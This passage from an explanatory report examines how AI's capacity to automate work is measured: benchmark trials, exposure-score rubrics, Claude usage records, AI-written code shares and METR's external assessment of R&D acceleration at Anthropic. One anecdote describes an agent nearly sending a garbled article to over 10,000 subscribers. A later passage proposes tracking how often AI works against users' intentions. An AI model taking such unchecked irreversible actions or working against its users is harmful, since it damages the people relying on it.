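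Most of the excluded work, apart from content writing, is probably harder for AI than the work in the tests. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system with a perfect score on their index might still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work the index omits. Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more time delegating and checking work once AI scores high on such tests, but they don't think high scores would mean that AI can take over whole professions.

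Some GDPval tasks may also become easier as they age. More than half involve research, usually on the live web, and about 5% are set at a time that has now passed. A model asked to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025 can now look up what happened.

### Trying AI on one's own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) proposes a simpler test. People should pick tasks that they really do at work, let AI try them, and repeat the trial regularly. This gives up some rigour in exchange for realism. In February 2026, the author tried it on three tasks and forecast when AI would succeed at each on its first attempt:

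| Task | Result | 50% chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a website that runs an economic model | It worked, but many predictions were wrong and features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | Readable, but with so many small errors that starting again was easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | It copied the main text to one site and invented the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

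The trial covered several things that the larger tests leave out. The article went through two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, which solved some problems and created others. Publishing it meant moving between several websites, which the author finds tedious but not difficult. A test that scores only the finished product would also not record that the agent's cursor at one point hovered over a button that would have sent the garbled version to more than 10,000 subscribers.

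The method has obvious weaknesses. One person chose the tasks, knew that AI had done the work, judged it by personal taste and spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each trial. The results apply to that person's job and to the models of early 2026. Epoch's larger trial in November 2026 tested six newer models and also found that none met its standard for an employee.

An employer can avoid some of these weaknesses when the work is repetitive. For example, a hospital could have its typists and an AI system transcribe the same week of dictation, then have doctors mark the errors without knowing which version was which. It could record how long the corrections took and repeat the trial with new recordings every few months. The hospital would learn little about other jobs, but its results would reflect its own accents, drug names and forms, and the time spent on checking.

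## Exposure scores: rating which tasks AI could help with

To produce exposure scores, raters read short descriptions of tasks and judge whether AI could help with each one. Researchers then average the ratings across each occupation's tasks. Exposure scores cover almost every occupation because nobody has to run AI on real work, which is slow and expensive. Even the broadest tests that do so cover only about 50 occupations or fields. Exposure scores are one form of task coverage, but they are based on raters' judgments rather than AI's measured performance.

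### From expert panels to rubrics

Frey and Osborne, whose 47% figure appeared in the first section, rated whole occupations. Their experts labeled 70 occupations, and they used a statistical model to extend those labels to the rest. Each occupation got a single probability of automation, so a paralegal's score doesn't show which parts of the job a machine might do.

Later researchers looked for more detailed evidence. Edward Felten and his co-authors linked advances in AI to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation, and gave an occupation a high score if its work depends on abilities in which AI has advanced. Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with that of task descriptions, and calculated separate scores for software, robots and AI. Both methods are indirect. Two jobs can need the same ability for quite different work, and a patented invention may never become a useful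 product.

Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock returned to human judgement, but applied it to separate work activities, using a rubric to rate how suitable each was for machine learning. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) adapted this approach to language models. Its scores became the standard, and in 2026 researchers were still using them to study employment.

The older scores can't substitute for the newer ones. With wages and the other scores held constant, Felten's score is almost unrelated to the score in *GPTs are GPTs*, and Frey and Osborne's probability has a slightly negative relationship with it. Eloundou and colleagues attribute negative relationships like this to physical work, which language models can't do.

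### Halving the time a task takes

Eloundou and colleagues call a task exposed if a language model, alone or with added software, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters imagine a worker of average skill with an ordinary laptop. Eloundou and colleagues admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is easy for raters to apply.

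Each task gets one of four labels:

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model can't halve the time | Repairing products that failed an inspection |
| E1 | A chatbot alone can halve the time | Translating a text |
| E2 | A chatbot alone can't, but software built on the model could | Searching a company's own documents |
| E3 | The model also needs to read or create images | Scanning images |

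The researchers merge E3 with E2 in all their calculations. The rubric describes an early-2023 model that can take in about 2,000 words and has no facts from the past year unless the user supplies them. Summarising a longer document therefore counts as E2.

The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to label all 19,265 task entries in O*NET. Together with people who already reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, they also labelled O*NET's 2,087 broader work activities and some of the tasks themselves.

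There are three ways to turn the labels into a score for an occupation:

α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share labelled E1 + ½ × share labelled E2

ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot alone can halve the time for three of them, four need added software to reach that saving, and AI doesn't help enough with the other three. Then α is 3/10, or 30%. β is (3 + ½ × 4)/10, or 50%, and ζ is (3 + 4)/10, or 70%. β gives half weight to the four tasks that need software to account for the extra investment the software would require.

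An occupation's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. For most of their occupation scores, Eloundou and colleagues give tasks that O*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of supplemental ones. If the three unexposed tasks were the only core tasks in this occupation, β would fall from 50% to 38%.

### Eighty per cent and nineteen per cent

The best-known result is that around 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use β, which gives half weight to tasks that need added software, so it isn't strictly a share of tasks. An occupation where every task needs added software has a β of 50% and counts as half exposed, even though a chatbot alone can't halve the time for any of its tasks.

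The 19% figure depends heavily on giving half weight to tasks that are exposed only with added software. By the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed is only 3% if those tasks get no weight, and up to 49% if they get full weight. The later journal version of *GPTs are GPTs* gives the two figures as 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs.

Exposure is highest in jobs that involve a lot of writing or programming, and it tends to rise with pay. Thirty-four occupations have no exposed tasks by any of the measures, among them dishwashers and roofers' helpers, two of the jobs in Nilsson's sample. Fully automating work would require machines that can do these jobs too, but a score based on language models would not reflect progress in robotics.

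### Faster work and replaced workers

A task can count as exposed under the rubric whether AI can do it alone or it always needs a person. The rubric also leaves out price. Exposure is therefore a weaker condition than even feasible automation, which requires a system that can do the job acceptably.

If each task in the ten-task occupation takes an hour and AI halves the time for all seven exposed tasks, the worker saves 3.5 hours out of ten. The exposure score ζ is 70%, but the time saved is 35%, and AI has not taken over any task. The saving could be larger, because half is the minimum reduction for a task to count as exposed, but the score doesn't measure how much larger.

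Eloundou and colleagues' rubric includes the example of an allergist prescribing medication. They label this task E2 because a model can suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription, although a doctor still has to make the final decision. They also label negotiating a contract E2, and note that many people would first have to agree to use the technology. They warn that a high score doesn't mean AI can fully automate an occupation's tasks.

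Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, try to separate assistance from replacement. They used a language model to classify 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies, labeling each exposed task by whether technology would mainly replace workers, mainly assist them, or could do either. In every country, more tasks are labeled as replacement than as assistance. However, roughly half of the exposed tasks are labeled as "could do either", so even a rubric designed to separate the two often doesn't. The atlas also covers robots and ordinary software, so its totals are not comparable with those in *GPTs are GPTs*.

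### Raters who disagree

In the original study, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed about 81% of the time. But each marked only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who picked that many at random would still agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.59 for β. The two sets of ratings agree better when averaged over whole occupations, but big differences remain. When added software was counted, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed, while the human raters found only 15.

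Exposure scores from newer models differ even more in their overall level. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three frontier models the same rubric and tasks. The highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in their review *AI Exposure Scores*, identify the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. These are from roughly the same period, so progress in AI can't explain much of the gap.

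*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor article by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a range of 14% to 51%, with GPT-4 included. The article describes these figures as the share of occupations with high direct exposure, whereas the paper's abstract refers to mean exposure. In both, the highest figure is 3.6 times the lowest, so they probably refer to the same numbers.

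Yin and colleagues also checked whether the choice of rater changes the conclusions of economic research. They compared how outcomes changed for more and less exposed workers, and then for more and less exposed counties. The size of the estimated effect on workers varied 2.4-fold depending on which model rated the tasks. For counties, one rater's scores gave a significant negative effect, while another's gave a positive effect too small to distinguish from zero.

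Other studies find much better agreement between models. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) applies 14 models to Chinese job advertisements and reports a reliability of 0.81 for a single model's exposure ratings, where 1 means that all models give identical ratings. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which uses a different rubric based on reinforcement learning, three models' scores for occupations correlate at 0.96 to 0.97.

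These findings are easier to reconcile if models mostly agree on how to rank jobs but some give higher scores than others. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds this pattern in British data. Mean exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 depending on the rater, but the share of jobs above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%. Counting jobs above a threshold exaggerates small differences in scores. If one rater gives three jobs scores of 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48, and another scores each job 0.1 higher, they rank the jobs the same way, but the first puts none above 0.5 and the second puts all three above it.

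Because of this, *Nine Raters, One Index* converts the scores to percentile ranks before any further analysis. This works for finding which jobs are most exposed, but it removes information needed to forecast full automation. Percentile ranks always average about 50, so their average would stay the same even if AI became able to help with every task in the economy.

Some of the agreement on order also comes from the easy distinction between desk work and physical work. The scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* correlate with β at about 0.92, but leaving out tasks that fail a check for physical work lowers the correlation to about 0.4. The two rubrics measure different things, so their scores don't need to match perfectly. But most of their agreement seems to be that AI is better suited to desk work, which a forecaster could have guessed without a score. Lund and colleagues note that ratings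 from the models Yin and colleagues tested differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

Better evidence could reduce disagreement between raters, but researchers have to choose how much weight to give added software. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) shows how much exposure scores depend on that choice. Seven open-weight models rated 18,796 O*NET tasks under a rubric for current AI agents, which can browse the web and use office programs. Each model had to split each task into smaller steps and base its label on the step that takes up most of the time, so that a minor step AI can speed up would not decide the label for the whole task.

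The researchers then varied the credit for tasks that need added software or image abilities, from none to full, and counted the US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5. The figures are in millions of workers:

| Credit for added software | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Average of seven models | Seven models weighted to fit Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
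| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 ratings, the share of workers counted as exposed can therefore range from 4% to 57%, without any change in what AI can do. The share more than triples when the credit for software-dependent tasks rises from 0.25 to 0.5. At a credit of 0.5, an occupation made up entirely of software-dependent tasks scores exactly 0.5, so replacing one of them with a directly exposed task lifts the occupation above the cutoff.

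The newer ratings are less sensitive to how much credit software-dependent tasks get, because the models used those labels less. GPT-4 gave them to 41% of tasks in 2023, while the seven models gave them to between 12% and 24%. The newer index can show more or fewer exposed workers than the old one, depending on the credit given to these tasks. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that more evidence about AI cannot settle how much credit is right, because that depends on what the index is for. Someone measuring what AI can speed up today should give little or no credit to software that nobody has built, while a forecaster looking several years ahead has more reason to include it.

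Scores for individual occupations also change a lot. In the version weighted to fit Claude use, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. A single published score is therefore weak evidence about any one job.

### Do exposed workers lose their jobs?

An exposure score can be valid without predicting unemployment, because workers who become faster with AI may keep their jobs and produce more. But many people use the scores as warnings of job loss, so it is worth checking whether they predict it.

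*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) tested several scores against records from state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020. No single score predicted unemployment rates, unemployment risk or the rate at which workers left their jobs, but a combination of scores did much better. Lund and colleagues summarise a later journal version with the same title. The individual scores were only weakly correlated, and some were negatively correlated. A weighted combination explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. It also added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region explained, for a total of 75.5%.

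This result is hard to interpret as an effect of AI. The period ends two years before ChatGPT came out, yet according to Lund and colleagues the combination includes the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. Language models can't have put people out of work in 2015, so if those scores helped predict unemployment, they must have picked up other characteristics of the occupations, such as how much routine office work they involve. The combination also gives more weight to the most informative scores, which makes it a forecast of unemployment rather than a measure of how much AI could do.

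A better test would look at the years since language models spread. Lund and colleagues describe an index that rates occupations against successive stages of AI capability. In a comparison of late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later, a ten-point rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points and slightly shorter working hours. The main problem with treating this association as an effect of AI is that exposed jobs were already doing worse before the technology arrived, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports. A study that compares only the months before and after ChatGPT could mistake the continuation of that decline for an effect of AI.

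Exposure scores can also be tested against actual AI use (see the next section), but some indices combine exposure ratings with records of use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that these hybrids are not independent evidence that people have adopted AI, because part of the score is the original judgement that they could adopt it.

### The doubt about tasks

Exposure scores all assume that an occupation is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues say it is unclear how far this is true. O*NET may leave out skills that a competent worker uses without thinking. Some tasks also have to be finished before others can start, so speeding up a later task may not help much. They write that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". A later section covers what happens when firms automate only some of the tasks in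 a job.

The descriptions also leave out a lot. For example, casino cashiers and online merchants share the O*NET activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions", although the cashier deals with customers in person and the merchant can do everything on a computer. The human raters mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to, so they could not have told the two apart. They also had little experience of most jobs, and Eloundou and colleagues accept that good labels would require people who know the work.

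### Re-estimated scores

The 2023 scores go out of date as AI improves. Ordinary AI systems can now search the web and read long documents, which the original rubric treated as requiring added software. Suppose this moves all four software-dependent tasks in the ten-task occupation from E2 to E1. α then rises from 30% to 70% and β from 50% to 70%, while ζ stays at 70%. If re-estimated regularly, α would therefore be the most useful of the three for tracking what AI can speed up now. ζ changes only when AI can help with tasks that raters had ruled out.

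Lund and colleagues cite a 26% rise in the best models' ECI value since GPT-4 as evidence that the exposure scores are out of date, although percentages mean little on that scale. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index to be updated regularly. The system adds new documents about AI to a collection, has the models rate a task again only if the passages most relevant to it have changed, and publishes a dated release alongside the old ones.

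New ratings bring back the problem of generous raters. If exposure doubles when a new model does the rating, AI may have improved or the new model may rate more generously. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin and her co-authors, who call the approach "circular" because they are using AI to measure AI. Having the new model rate every task twice, once for the AI of 2023 and once for today's, could reduce the problem because both dates would have the same rater. The model might still misjudge what the older systems could do.

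The tasks need updating too. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) rates job advertisements instead of a fixed list, and finds differences that O*NET misses: exposure varies between junior and senior posts in the same occupation and changes over time. But if employers stop advertising work they have given to AI, exposure measured this way could fall because automation is advancing.

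A fixed list also doesn't account for location. Garg and colleagues found that the share of tasks open to automation ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43% of the ratings counted a task as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones, often because firms lacked suitable machines or digital records. Scores adjusted for each country also predicted firms' use of AI better than fixed scores in 19 of 23 European comparisons, which is some evidence that the adjustments reflect real differences between countries.

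### Evidence and ensembles

Another fix is to give the raters evidence. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) first asked a model to label tasks from their descriptions alone. More than 20% of the labels changed when they adjusted only the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. When they supplied news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace, fewer than 1.6% changed. Where the two methods disagreed, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases.

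Stable labels can still be wrong, since a model that reads the same misleading article every time will give the same wrong answer. The researchers' later index also gives the method less support, because its evidence and accompanying instructions lowered the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311 but did not clearly improve the ranking of tasks. The news articles came mostly from business and technology outlets, which report more on offices than on physical work, so a roofer's low score may partly reflect a lack of coverage.

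Combining several raters reduces each one's influence. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, the consensus of 14 models has a reliability of at least 0.95, compared with 0.81 for one model's exposure ratings. But averaging removes only errors that differ between models. If they were all trained on the same overconfident articles about AI, their average will be overconfident too. Weighting the models to match real use can introduce a new bias. When Mouchel and colleagues fitted their seven models to records of Claude use, 92% of the tasks showed no use, so half of the weight went to the model with the lowest scores.

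Yin and her co-authors recommend that any study based on AI ratings report its results for several models. Mouchel and colleagues would also like people with experience in the occupations to label a random sample of the disputed tasks. Those labels would be better informed, but they would still be opinions, and the rubric is about how long tasks take, which researchers can measure. They could time paralegals and typists on a sample of their rated tasks, with and without AI, and have someone who doesn't know which work was done with AI compare the quality.

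## Usage records: which tasks AI is given

Companies that run AI systems record what people ask those systems to do. Unlike exposure scores, these records describe work people have already given to AI. The best-known series is the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Anthropic has reported on users of its Claude models since early 2025.

### From a conversation to a task

When a paralegal pastes a contract into Claude and asks for a summary, the conversation may fall into Anthropic's sample. If it does, a model matches it to the O*NET task it most resembles, and the researchers see only the totals. Anthropic (2026) also has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as whether it was for work, study or private life, how much Claude decided for itself, and whether Claude succeeded.

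A further label describes how the person and Claude divided the work. A conversation counts as automation if Claude completes the task with little or no input from the person. This includes plain instructions ("translate this document") and requests followed by small corrections. It counts as augmentation if the person learns something, works through the task with Claude or gets feedback on a draft. Then:

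automation share = automated conversations / all conversations

In usage records, "automation" has a weaker meaning than it does elsewhere in this subject. An unusable translation still counts as automated, because the label describes what the person asked for, not the quality of the result. The separate success rating only partly fixes this, because Claude bases it on the conversation alone, which doesn't show whether, for example, a paralegal later threw the summary away.

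### The newest figures

The newest edition of the Index is from June 2026. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard still gave 26 June as its last update.

People use Claude for many tasks, but for some far more than others. In data from November 2025, Anthropic found over 3,000 different work tasks, roughly a sixth of the entries in O*NET. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations in the Claude app. The Decoder reported that their share had fallen to 19% by February 2026 and that programming was still the largest use, at 35%.

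In the November data, slightly more than half of the app's conversations were augmentation. Automation was far more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, since a program can send Claude a thousand invoices without any back-and-forth.

The product also affects how much people delegate. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its programming tool, than in its chat and office products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of work. For blog posts, for example, the median chat took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Some of the difference in autonomy could be due to Claude Code users choosing better models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both groups used Claude Sonnet. The automation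 share can therefore rise because users switch products, even if the model hasn't improved.

Counting conversations also became less informative as the work got longer, because every conversation counts the same regardless of length. A conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median one, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many.

### Observed exposure

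Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, used the company's records of Claude use to give each occupation a score they call *observed exposure*. They combined the records with O*NET's task lists for about 800 occupations and Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. A task counts in full if people mostly use Claude to automate it, and half if they mostly use Claude for assistance.

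Take the occupation from the previous section, with ten equally important tasks, seven of which AI could help with. Suppose people use Claude for four of those seven, handing over one and getting assistance with three:

observed exposure = (1 + ½ × 3) / 10 = 25%

The corresponding theoretical figure is 70%. Gaps in real data are just as wide. *The Entry-Level Signal* reports that Massenkoff and McCrory found 33% coverage for computer and mathematical occupations, compared with a theoretical 94%.

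Delayed adoption is only one possible cause of the 61-point gap, so the gap may overstate how much work AI will soon take over. Some programmers haven't adopted AI, but others use a competitor's product, which Anthropic cannot see. Counting assistance at half weight also lowers the usage figure, even where everyone uses Claude. And the theoretical ratings may be too generous.

Observed exposure has a clear advantage over the older scores because it counts a task only once AI use appears, whereas a rater can credit AI with a task that nobody manages to use it for. However, it is one of the hybrid indices mentioned in the previous section, so it still depends partly on raters.

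### How the denominator changes the answer

"AI does 30% of the work" could describe very different situations, depending on what the percentage is a share of. Here is an invented week for one paralegal:

| Task | Times done | Hours without AI | Times AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise documents | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Draft letters | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Interview clients | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| File papers at court | 5 | 5 | 0 |

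The paralegal hands over ten of the summaries completely and works through the other 20 pieces with AI, with one conversation for each. The same week gives all of these figures:

| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks for which AI was used at all | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| Pieces of work that involved AI | 30 / 80 | 38% |
| Conversations that were automated | 10 / 30 | 33% |
| Working hours that involved AI | 10 / 40 | 25% |
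| Working hours handed over to AI | 2.5 / 40 | 6% |

The last figure comes closest to measuring actual automation, if the ten summaries were good enough to use. It is also the hardest to obtain, because a provider doesn't know how many hours its users work or what they do when they aren't using AI.

Many published figures resemble the first row. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that 49% of jobs now involve AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. A task can count even if most people in the occupation never use AI for it. Such figures also tend to rise with sample size, because larger samples include rarer tasks.

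An Anthropic paper on the economy in 2030 gives separate numbers for the share of tasks AI affects, how often people use it for those tasks, and the share of its work that is fully automated. In the mildest scenario, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes it, AI affects a fifth of the economy's tasks and people use it in a fifth of the cases it could handle. If all tasks are equally common, people use AI in 4% of all cases (20% × 20%). The fully automated share of AI's work is three-quarters in the middle scenario and 90% in the most extreme one.

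### Whose work the records describe

Claude's users are not typical workers. About 30% of the people who answered Anthropic's 2026 survey had computer or mathematical jobs, similar to that group's share of Claude use, but only 4% of Americans have such jobs. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that programming made up only about 4% of messages, and that by mid-2025 more than 70% had nothing to do with work. Differences in the studies' dates and methods are unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 35%. Forecasters who had only Claude's records would overestimate how much of AI use is programming, but they might miss how far programming has changed if they had only ChatGPT's.

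The records also don't show the user's occupation. Anthropic infers an occupation from the task, so a manager who asks for a spreadsheet formula may be counted as an analyst. This happens often. Managers were 23% of the survey's respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Low use for a task therefore doesn't mean the people who normally do it avoid AI.

Data on scientists allow a direct comparison between a task's share of AI use and its share of working time. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions and estimated that data analysis takes up 27.6% of researchers' time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, it accounted for 33.7% of all the sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. Using the Claude Code figure to estimate how much of scientists' work is data analysis would overstate its share by about three-quarters.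 The surveyed scientists also rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

Labels made by a model add errors, as they do in exposure scores, because matching a conversation to one of thousands of similar task descriptions takes judgement. Changing that model can also shift the measured share of each task when people's behaviour hasn't changed. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as AI systems interact more with one another, perhaps in ways that simple classifiers can't capture.

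### Asking workers and firms

Surveys can cover what a provider's records miss. In 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 answers to the respondents' Claude use. On average, the share people reported was higher than their occupation's observed exposure and lower than its theoretical score. People in occupations that scored high on either measure also reported higher shares, which is modest evidence that all three measures reflect something real.

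Respondents with at least 15 years' experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year. Those who delegate most to Claude put it higher, either because they have seen what it can finish or because people who already think it can do more also delegate more. All respondents were fairly regular Claude users, and only 12% were women, so the averages don't describe workers in general.

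Epoch AI's polling, which addresses delegation more directly, finds that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. When a conversation is classified under an O*NET task in usage records, the whole task counts as covered, although AI may have done only a few minutes of it. Epoch thinks a shift to using AI for whole tasks would signal greater disruption to come.

Surveys of firms are broader than usage records but less detailed. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In late 2025 it widened the question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so answers from before and after the change are not directly comparable. On the newer question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis,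 August 2026). This share doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a hospital where one clerk asks a chatbot about a form counts the same as one that uses AI for all its dictation.

### Code at the AI developers

AI companies have the most detailed records of their own work, and they have gone further than most employers in delegating it to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Google has since reported 75%. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its products and systems in May.

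These percentages measure the share of code that AI writes, not the share of programmers' effort it replaces. If an engineer who writes 100 lines a day starts getting another 400 from AI, the AI share is 80%, though the engineer types as much as before. The extra lines might be valuable, or they might be tests and experiments that nobody would have paid a person to write. An engineer may also spend all day deciding what to build and checking the result, and the share of code doesn't count that time.

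Anthropic's other measures suggest that counting code overstates the change. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, reports that code commits (saved sets of changes to a program) rose 5.1-fold, contracts processed 3.1-fold and deals closed 1.7-fold. Deals depend on customers, who have not sped up. The researchers also caution that more code isn't necessarily better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

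Hours are no easier to interpret. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents that employees direct worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. But Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the six hours include this waiting, only about 1.2 hours are active work. Even among non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produce would take half the working week. Hochstein (2026) adds in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

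Anthropic has tried to measure responsibility more directly. In September 2026 it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This is a better measure than lines of code because it concerns who carries the work forward. But people still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The rise is hard to interpret without human ratings of the same work.

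### METR's check from outside

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and algorithms, staff surveys, and code records, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It first asked how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, which is an outcome, and then how much of that change was due to AI.

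Its main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was that the pace had doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had earlier estimated a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

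METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2 times its old rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), and AI raises it by roughly 60%, to 1.9 times the old rate.

Staff believed the effect was far larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In a May review, METR (2026) had already found an earlier staff survey of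 little use and concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case that the risk from automated research was very low.

According to the assessment, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. This can be consistent with the 26% figure if Claude leads many supervised pieces of work while people still make the most important contributions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly interprets METR's conclusions to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

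There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. Like Epoch's index, Anthropic's favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check most of the argument. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, including unwelcome ones. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

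### Better records of automated research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research and development, because benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated it in practice. Several would address the weaknesses of code shares and staff polls:

| Metric | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Trials that compare people and AI | A measured effect in place of a reported one |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people have stopped doing |
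| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people for the same progress |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from staff to computing |
| Distribution of computing | What the company uses its chips for |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people have handed over important choices |
| Lists of what AI has permission to do | How far AI can act without asking |

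Others concern oversight, such as how often AI works against its users' intentions and how many of its errors get past human reviewers.

A change in any one metric has several possible explanations. Capital's share of spending can rise because chips become more expensive, as they did in 2026, and the number of researchers can grow even while AI takes over much of their old work. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together. If researchers spent less time on experiments, the company needed fewer researchers for each advance, and a controlled trial showed AI doing the experiments well, the combined evidence of automation would be much stronger than any share of code written by AI.

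Time records would probably add the most information for the least effort. A company could record how many hours its researchers spend on each kind of work, including checking AI's output, and so measure shares of hours instead of shares of conversations. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published. Totals would show the trend without revealing any one company's methods, but outsiders would still have to trust the companies' own counts.

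## Why covered tasks do not add up to automated jobs

If AI can do 60% of tasks, that does not mean it can replace 60% of workers unless a system that can do tasks one at a time can also do them in sequence, output rises in proportion to the tasks machines take over, and the list of tasks matches the work people do for pay.

People can expect AI to cover most of their tasks without expecting to lose their jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of Anthropic's staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Yet 95% of staff expect the company to employ more people within a year, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The two forecasts are for different dates, so both could be right even if jobs disappear later.

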